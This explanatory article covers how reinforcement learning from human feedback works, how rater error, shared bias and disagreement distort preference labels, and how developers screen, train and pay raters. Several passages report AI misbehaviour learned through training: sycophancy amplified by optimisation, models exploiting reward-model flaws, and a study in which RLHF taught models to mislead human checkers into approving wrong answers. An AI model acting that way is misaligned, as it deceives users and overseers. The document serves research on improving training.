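# Combining human raters with other signals to train AI

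## How does training on human feedback work, and where do raters distort it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers turned to it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. The people who judge the answers are called raters, or in some papers annotators or labellers. Raters make mistakes, share habits and disagree with each other. The model is trained only on the judgments they record, which may differ from what they meant.

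In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raters who had supplied none of the training labels also favoured InstructGPT.

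### From two answers to a trained model

The InstructGPT pipeline became the standard template. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to copy them. After that, the raters mainly compared answers instead of writing them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so a recent source is worth checking. The rater prefers the second answer. The preference label records that choice, but not whether the rater knew the right name, liked the caveat or just trusted the longer reply.

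The label is also only relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer can be wrong as long as the other one is worse. Training often discards the strength of the preference too. Anthropic's early work collected choices on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for training. Ouyang and colleagues saved rater time by asking raters to rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one inattentive ranking can add 36 related labels to the data.

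Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

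The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. With a difference of 0, the probability is 50%. With a difference of 1 it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%. Only differences matter, so adding five points to every score changes none of the predictions, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The formula is a tractable way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, cautions against reading it as a claim that human values are really a single number.

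Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1 point above B, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. If A is ahead by 5, a label for B adds about 5. Misclicks on easy pairs therefore have the largest effect on the scores, which is a problem because people do misclick on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted chance that the rater picks A when A is ahead by 1 then falls from 73% to about 71%, and no prediction can go above 95%.

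In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can end in over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, because the language model has drifted to answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

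average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model trained only to imitate. The number τ sets how heavily training penalizes that distance. The penalty for a given distance is the same whether the change is a real improvement or exploits a habit of the raters.

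The penalty also determines how strongly training amplifies a preference. The exact solution of this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/τ) and rescales. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at τ = 1, which matches the raters. At τ = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At τ = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so an answer that about a quarter of raters would have chosen almost never appears. Real training only approximates this solution, but the effect runs in the same direction. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the same labels, so any distortions in the labels carry over.

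### What can lie behind an unexpected label

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of about 1, whether the other 27 misread the question or understood it and prefer B. It also fits the same difference if 46 raters prefer A while the other 54 have no preference and split evenly. A remedy for one of these situations can do harm in another.

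The simplest distortion is random error, such as a tired rater clicking on the right-hand answer when they meant to choose the left-hand one. These errors differ from rater to rater, so collecting more labels averages them out. If three raters each mislabel one pair in ten, independently, their majority vote is wrong on fewer than three pairs in a hundred.

Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that most raters share. Suppose two explanations of how to boil an egg are equally good, but one has headings, bullet points and three extra paragraphs. If most raters mistake length and formatting for quality, three hundred of them will produce the same wrong label as three, but the label will look more certain. Lambert lists length and formatting among the known biases, along with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth. Sycophancy is especially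 hard to correct through instructions because people often don't think to include it in the criteria they give raters. Correcting a shared bias requires changing what raters see or are asked, or adding evidence from another source.

Raters can also disagree because their values differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other lists some methods. Two careful raters can choose differently, and both labels are accurate, but a majority vote discards one of them. Developers need to record the split and decide openly whose view should govern, or whether the model should answer different people differently. Ordinary reward models do not show the split. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs predicted about as clear a winner on pairs that divided the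 raters as on pairs where the raters agreed, even when every individual label was used in training.

Finally, a rater may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a PRISM rater who scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The average of 53 looks like a lukewarm opinion, but the rater probably had none. Survey researchers have called such responses non-attitudes since the 1960s. The sensible treatment is to let raters decline and to drop or discount the label. Christiano and colleagues used a version of this in 2017, letting raters mark two clips as equal or impossible to compare and leaving the incomparable pairs out of the data.

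In a milder version of this problem, people form a preference on the spot. One rater gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply looked balanced one time and evasive the other. These results call for some caution because a 100-point scale leaves more room for variation than a choice between two answers, and because the researchers sorted their cases partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason for a preference. They also acknowledge that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, reflect stable preferences.

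Asking again helps to separate these cases. In idealised form the patterns look like this:

| Behind the label | The same rater judges the pair again | Other raters judge the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually corrects the slip | Mostly choose the other answer |
| Shared bias | Repeats the choice | Mostly make the same choice |
| Disagreement about values | Repeats the choice | Split, each holding to a view |
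| No settled preference | May choose differently | Scatter, with no stable camps |

Bias that raters share is hard to detect because it produces the same pattern of ratings as a correct consensus. Distinguishing the two requires a reference label, which comes from experts, careful checking or an objective test. Ghafouri and colleagues identify another problem that the ratings can hide: raters may interpret the question differently. One may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Because each rater is consistent, the result looks like a clash of values, but the cause is an unclear question and the remedy is to clarify it.

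In practice, developers often cannot run even these simple tests. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement was error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most methodology sections of major RLHF papers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers. Re-reading correlated with agreement, and long, looping paths through the text correlated with disagreement, but a looping path could reflect doubt, a hard question or inattention.

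A richer statistical model, with its own parameters for each rater and each item, might make a taxonomy unnecessary by absorbing whatever structure the errors have. Research in language processing has moved partly in this direction. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a shift from methods that assume one hidden true label to methods that predict how different people will label the same item. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions are available, but they object that extra parameters still put answers from raters who have no opinion on the same scale as weak opinions, even though only the weak opinions carry information about values. The objection seems logically sound, but they admit that it is still an open question whether acting on it produces better reward models.

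### Whose judgment is the label meant to capture?

A label is distorted when it differs from the judgment it is supposed to capture, so distortion has no meaning until someone has specified that judgment. For example, raters as a group tend to prefer long answers, though Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A preference for length distorts a label meant to record which answer is more accurate, but it is part of the data if the label is meant to record what people like.

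Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. InstructGPT mostly followed the first model, and its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". A rater who disagrees with the designers is mistaken under that model, but under the authority model the disagreement may be something the designers should respect. Coyne adds that vague instructions leave raters guessing which role they have, and that this may partly explain the low agreement among raters in many datasets.

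There are three kinds of remedy. Rater calibration brings people to a common standard through selection, training and feedback, or adjusts their labels statistically for known habits. Structured protocols replace the single overall choice with defined questions, criteria or steps. Hybrid feedback combines human judgments with at least one other source, such as an AI rater (a model that judges another model's answers), an automatic check, users' reactions or later outcomes. Each can backfire when used on the wrong problem. Calibration, for instance, can remove honest disagreement along with carelessness, and Coyne argues that coaching raters towards the designers' view destroys the independence that any authority they might have would depend on.

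Keeping human feedback central in a hybrid system could mean that people supply the labels, set the standard, or check the result. People did all three for InstructGPT: contractors made the comparisons, researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases, and contractors judged the finished models. In Constitutional AI, a model produces the labels by judging answers against written principles, but people still set the standard if they choose those principles.

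*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the third. OpenAI's model GPT-4o decided whether each answer met each criterion on a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. The researchers then checked 600 of these decisions by hand, across 100 answers, and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most of the disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. Here people checked the labels but did not supply them. A company could also do the reverse, training on millions of clicks from its users and letting an AI rater alone test the finished model. Outsiders cannot tell how far today's leading models pass even the first test because, as Lambert notes, the balance of human and AI preference data used to train them is unknown.

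## How large are the distortions, and which survive averaging over many raters?

Pooling many labels is the simplest defence against raters' mistakes. A developer can ask several people about the same pair of answers and take the majority, or pool labels through the reward model, which fits one set of scores to thousands of them. Both methods rely on the mistakes cancelling out.

Suppose five raters judge a pair independently, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

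10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

So five fairly unreliable people produce a label that is right 84% of the time. Now take a pair in which the worse answer is longer and sounds more confident, and suppose this misleads enough people to bring each rater's chance down to 40%. The same sum gives 32%. On this pair a vote is worse than asking one person, and adding voters makes it worse still:

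| Each rater's chance of being right | Two raters agree | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 52% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 82% | 1% | Almost never |

Real datasets mix ordinary pairs with misleading ones, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy can miss the damage. If a single rater is right 70% of the time on nine pairs in ten and 40% of the time on the rest, that rater's overall accuracy is 67%, while a majority of 25 such raters reaches 90%. On the misleading pairs, however, taking the majority lowers accuracy from 40% to 15%, and a reward model learns from those pairs that length and confidence earn a high score.

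### How consistent are individual raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored out of 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs, or 20%.

A robustness check in the same paper gives a rate of 55% from about 44,000 pairs, and the researchers do not explain why it is so much higher than 20%. One possible reason is that the check matches pairs by prompt. PRISM participants often saw several models answer the same prompt, so the larger pool may include different answers that deserved different scores. The 20% figure seems safer.

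In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had nothing to have a preference about, as with the greeting described earlier. They sorted only cases that were already inconsistent, so this proportion can't be applied to all preference labels.

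Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains scores from 100 raters for how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Nobody scored the same request twice, so the researchers compared each rater's scores on three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning but different in wording. In 17% of the 281 comparisons, the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

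The average scores for these pairs matter more for pooling. One pair asked in two ways how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. About 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points between the versions, but the individual changes nearly cancelled out, with mean scores of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor pair, a similar share of raters (24%) moved by that much, but the mean across 91 people fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so averaging did not remove the effect of wording. The reactor result comes from only one pair, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests. Still, the comparison illustrates why developers cannot use the number of inconsistent raters to work out how much distortion will remain after averaging.

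### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at what would change if a developer dropped the less consistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance of that rater's scores across randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters to remove. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences between raters.

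The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. In the detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called it harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half, but the paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The paper also does not compare its filtering with removing half the raters at random, which would flip some prompts near the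 threshold by chance.

Removing the less consistent raters makes the data stricter as well as more consistent, because those raters were more lenient. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their mean harm score was −0.65.

Removing raters who look inconsistent may well discard sincere minority views. Each theme contains both mild and serious requests, so a rater who sees no harm in asking where a chief executive went to college, but a lot in asking for schoolchildren's personal details, will give very different scores within the privacy theme and may look inconsistent. A rater who disapproves of every question about a named person will look reliable. The ratio can thus penalise raters for drawing distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can remove valid signal along with noise, and they leave open whether it improves a reward model.

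Checking whether a rater answers a repeated question the same way is a fairer basis for removing them, and it is cheap. In one worked example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass this test, because they will make the same choice both times.

### Biases that raters share

Most of the well-known evidence of shared biases dates from 2023 and 2024.

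The most studied bias is a preference for agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Both raters and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake over a truthful answer. All five commercial assistants tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, behaved sycophantically.

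Developers have paid more attention to sycophancy since then, especially after OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. Anthropic reported that its later model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on the company's measures of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. But a developer can make a model less sycophantic with other training data or extra penalties while raters still prefer agreement as much as before, so the 2023 finding about people may still hold.

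Confident wording is another source of shared error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues (2023) had models answer in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors that crowd raters marked with those that expert raters found. The crowd raters missed more of the errors in assertive answers. A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to score confident answers highly even when their content is wrong.

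*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether training exploits this kind of weakness. The researchers gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's work, but the work was correct no more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so these figures do not apply directly to today's systems or to professional raters with more time. The experiment's main strength is that it measured both approval and correctness.

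Raters may also change their behaviour because they know what the labels are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman et al., 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Participants who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up money to do so, and kept doing so in a later session when their choices no longer trained anything. They seem to have been trying to teach the system to be fair. Averaging over more participants would not remove this shift, because it goes in one direction.

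Whether labels from people who know they are training an AI count as distorted depends on the purpose. They are inaccurate if a company wants to predict how people act in everyday life, but may be the better data if it wants the standards people think an AI should follow. Labels that favor sycophantic or assertive answers are harder to defend this way when the question has a correct answer.

### How training enlarges a small bias

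A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the answer's reward score. As explained earlier, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight w = e^(r/τ), where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation, and then rescales. The share of answers that endorse the false belief therefore changes by

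Cov(A, w) / average of w

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers to the prompt. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In words, training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight than correcting ones. If p is the share of agreeing answers at the start, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change can also be written as

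p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / average of w

Suppose a model endorses the user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one. At τ = 0.5, agreeing answers get 2.72 times the weight of correcting ones, and their share rises to 54%. At τ = 0.1, it rises to 98%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model is confident about the facts, since there are few agreeing answers to amplify. That protection weakens as τ falls. With the same score gap, a starting share of 1% rises to 3% at τ = 0.5 and to 60% at τ = 0.1.

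Under weak optimisation, only average scores matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones, so a reward model that favours correction on average can still push the trained model towards agreement. Similarly, one that favours agreement on average can push it towards correction.

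The gap in scores can come only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer. For each such pair, the raters' preference can be expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the proportion who prefer the agreeing answer divided by the proportion who prefer the correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the agreeing answers get a higher mean reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

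This differs slightly from saying that raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.1, because the one very low win rate outweighs the nine slightly favorable ones. Their mean reward is therefore lower than that of the corrections. Counting how often raters side with the user can give the wrong sign for this difference in reward.

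The bias also need not favour one side of a debate. If raters reward responses that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes a policy, a dataset with equal numbers of supporters and opponents will still teach the reward model that agreement is good. Balancing the political opinions in the prompts does not fix this.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers supporting the user scored higher on average. This share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.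 The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so human feedback does not always reward flattery.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. An openly available model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

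These results are stronger evidence for the account of how optimisation works than for the claim that the distortion originates in rater bias, because the experiment started from finished reward models and did not examine individual labels. For the link from rater to reward model, Shapira and colleagues rely on their theorems and on the 2023 findings of Sharma and colleagues. The instruction that produced the agreeing answers may also have made them sound warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this confound but did not control for length or tone.

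Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias toward agreement should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that endorses it. Developers could test this without training a new model from scratch by having other people label the same pairs and checking whether the preference for agreement shrinks. As a remedy, the paper proposes a penalty on agreement in the reward. An earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) gives this idea some support, but Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether their minimal version works better than cruder ones.

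### Could tired or distressed raters shift the labels together?

The biases described so far depend on the answers or on the purpose of the task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could also bias their preferences. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse or self-harm under time pressure may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction.

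The paper does not test this hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers look for violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that there is much less direct evidence about people who compare model answers, and none that strain changed a particular model's training data.

An example with illustrative inputs shows how a modest effect could survive averaging. Suppose that 20% of labels come from strained raters, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Over the whole dataset, the preference moves by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. It corresponds to a difference in reward of only 0.12, but at τ = 0.1 that difference multiplies the odds between the two answers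 by 3.3. A model that started out choosing them equally often would then give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes the average less precise than the number of raters would suggest. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. This correlation does not change the 3-point shift, which would remain even if every rater worked alone.

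A company could use its own records to look for the effect directly, by comparing the same person's choices early and late in a shift, or before and after a run of distressing prompts, while holding the topic, instructions and model version constant. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because public datasets rarely record a rater's workload or what they read earlier in the day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study on public models, but it would only check whether their measures of emotional style work, and they say it could not trace a difference in style back to the raters.

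### Three yardsticks for a remedy

Studies of remedies tend to report one of agreement with other raters, accuracy against reference labels, or the behaviour of the trained model. One can improve while another worsens, so it matters which one a study used.

**Agreement with other raters** is the easiest to measure and detects careless or confused work. It cannot reveal a shared bias, because the raters being compared make the same mistake. In the table at the start, two raters agree 58% of the time when each is right on 70% of pairs, and 82% of the time when each is right on only 10%. A training course would raise agreement whether it taught everyone to check facts or to choose the longer answer.

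The same problem affects the usual test of a reward model, which is how well it predicts labels that developers kept out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same pool of raters, the test cannot expose a bias that the pool shares. A reward model that reproduces the bias scores higher. New raters help only if they don't share the bias. Raters who had supplied no training labels also preferred InstructGPT, but new raters can like long or agreeable answers as much as the original raters do.

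**Accuracy against reference labels** can expose a shared bias, but only if whoever produced the labels does not have it. An expert who judges quickly may also be swayed by confident wording, so documented facts, program test results, and slow checks against sources are safer references. The choice of test items also matters. In the mixed dataset above, overall accuracy rose from 67% to 90% while accuracy on the misleading pairs fell. A good test therefore includes pairs where the suspected bias favors the wrong answer, such as a short correct answer next to a long wrong one, and reports their results separately. Questions of value may have no reference label.

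**Behaviour of the trained model** is the most direct measure, because training can magnify any distortions the remedy leaves behind. The cleanest experiment trains two models from the same starting point with the same strength of optimisation, one on the original labels and one on the improved labels, then compares how often each is correct or gives in to a user's mistake. Best-of-N selection approximates this with less work, since it requires only two reward models and a supply of answers. Both methods need a final check that does not depend on the raters' impressions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more of the model's answers after training, so their votes alone would have made the training look successful.

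## Can selecting and training raters improve their labels?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers trained language models on freelance raters' choices of the best of several texts. The raters liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Raters and researchers made the same choice 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. The raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source.

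For the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put far more work into the raters. They also used larger models and collected labels in large batches, so the better summaries can't be attributed to rater training alone. Their account of the labelling and the one for InstructGPT two years later are still unusually detailed. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

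### Screening

In a screening test, candidates label items that the developer has already labelled, and the developer keeps those whose answers match. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers. They also had candidates write replies to delicate prompts, scored the replies from 1 to 7, and looked for an average of about 6. They asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge, because they wanted the team to cover a broad range and could not legally hire by demographic group. They made the final choice subjectively.

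Such a test can catch carelessness and misunderstanding, but a short one does so poorly. Suppose the pass mark is 80% on 20 questions. A candidate who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, but one who is right only 70% of the time has a 24% chance. If people who fail can try once more with new questions, the weaker candidate's chance rises to 42%, even if they learned nothing in between. With 100 questions and one attempt, the weaker candidate's chance is below 2%.

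*MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, trained raters with live sessions, written guidelines and practice tests. Raters who scored below 80% had to retrain. The researchers labelled the test items themselves and used English examples, so passing shows that a rater understood the guidelines but is weaker evidence that they can recognise the wrong tone in another language.

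The answer key may also be unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs, plus or minus 4 points. If each researcher makes independent mistakes about a single right answer, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect rater would match any one researcher on only about 84% of pairs.

There is little evidence that screening improved the labels. The screened InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, so this doesn't show that screening made agreement worse. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

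### Instructions, practice and feedback

Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few raters, then wrote instructions for everyone else. New raters did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. On some pairs, they got immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. After that, they could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or sometimes on a video call.

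This kind of feedback can correct a misunderstanding that several raters share, such as thinking that a good summary should copy the source. It can also correct other shared biases, but only if the developer knows about them and doesn't share them. When raters judged the finished InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues told them to mark down rambling answers. They also explained that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should reject the premise. These instructions directly address the biases towards length and agreement, but the researchers did not measure how much difference they made.

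The instructions themselves can also be a problem. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, then reversed that priority for the final evaluation. A rater who followed the first instructions perfectly could therefore produce labels that were wrong under the second, and more practice would not have helped.

In the summarisation project, raters matched researchers 77% of the time on the subset of pairs with the most researcher labels, slightly more often than researchers matched each other. Estimated agreement across all the training data was 73%. No untrained group judged the same pairs, so these figures don't show how much the training contributed. Taking the majority of three raters' votes raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the remaining error was random.

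Discussion had a larger effect. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of that increase probably came from people noticing details they had missed, and some may have come from one person deferring to another.

Commercial data collection still includes a calibration period. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract, costing about $500,000, in which the first weeks are spent partly on refining the task and the developer expects to throw away more of the early data than of the later data. Teams hope the data will improve their model by the fourth or fifth week.

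### Hidden questions and checks for drift

Raters who pass a test may still skim when the real work starts, so developers mix in questions with known answers, often called golden questions, without telling raters which they are. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 through the labelling company Scale, which kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. The test items looked just like the real ones at first, but as training changed the model, its new answers began to look different, which could have helped raters spot the test items. Golden questions therefore need replacing as the model changes.

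Like any reference labels, golden questions reveal a bias that raters share only if it favours the wrong answer on some of the questions. A more basic difficulty, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, is that preference data often have no true answer to test against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that the link between label quality and the trained model's performance is unclear, so it is hard to decide how high a standard is worth paying for.

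Stiennon and colleagues kept checking their raters in two ways. Each rater got about 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model. If raters as a group had started to prefer one source more often, their standards would probably have changed. The researchers found no clear drift.

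The second check can detect a change that affects all raters, which comparing raters with each other would miss. But it needs a lot of data to detect a small change. Each of the two batches needs about 2,200 of these repeated comparisons for a shift from 50% to 53% to reach two standard errors. The check also can't detect a bias that was there from the beginning.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying a fixed amount per label rewards speed. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour instead. Developers can also pay a bonus for doing well on golden questions.

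Suppose a rater gets 90% of questions right when working carefully and 70% when skimming, and earns a bonus for getting at least 80% of the golden questions right. With 20 golden questions, working carefully raises the chance of the bonus from 24% to 96%. This is worthwhile for the rater if the bonus is more than about 1.4 times the payment they would want for the extra effort. With only five golden questions, working carefully raises the chance from 53% to 92%, so the bonus has to be about 2.6 times that payment. If raters can recognise the golden questions, they can work carefully on those and skim the rest.

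*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tests whether it matters how well the questions blend in. Using participants from Prolific, a site for online studies, the researchers compared ordinary-looking preference questions with questions that contained an explicit instruction, a common attention check in surveys. The ordinary-looking questions were better at identifying raters who were accurate on the rest of the task. This supports using them to find good raters, but it doesn't establish that a bonus makes people more accurate, which would require a comparison with people on flat pay.

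The paper also proposes choosing golden questions by certainty, for instance by using the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. This is cheap, but it could build in biases that raters share with the model. A reward model that has learned to favour length may be confident that the longer answer is better when the shorter one is, and the developer would then pay raters to make the same mistake. Paying raters for agreeing with each other has a similar problem, because a rater who notices that the shorter answer is correct can earn more by choosing the longer one if they expect everyone else to choose it.

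### Can training change how people judge?

Unlike the OpenAI projects, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of training. The researchers used a driving game in which the right behaviour is known, so they could check both the labels and what an algorithm learned from them.

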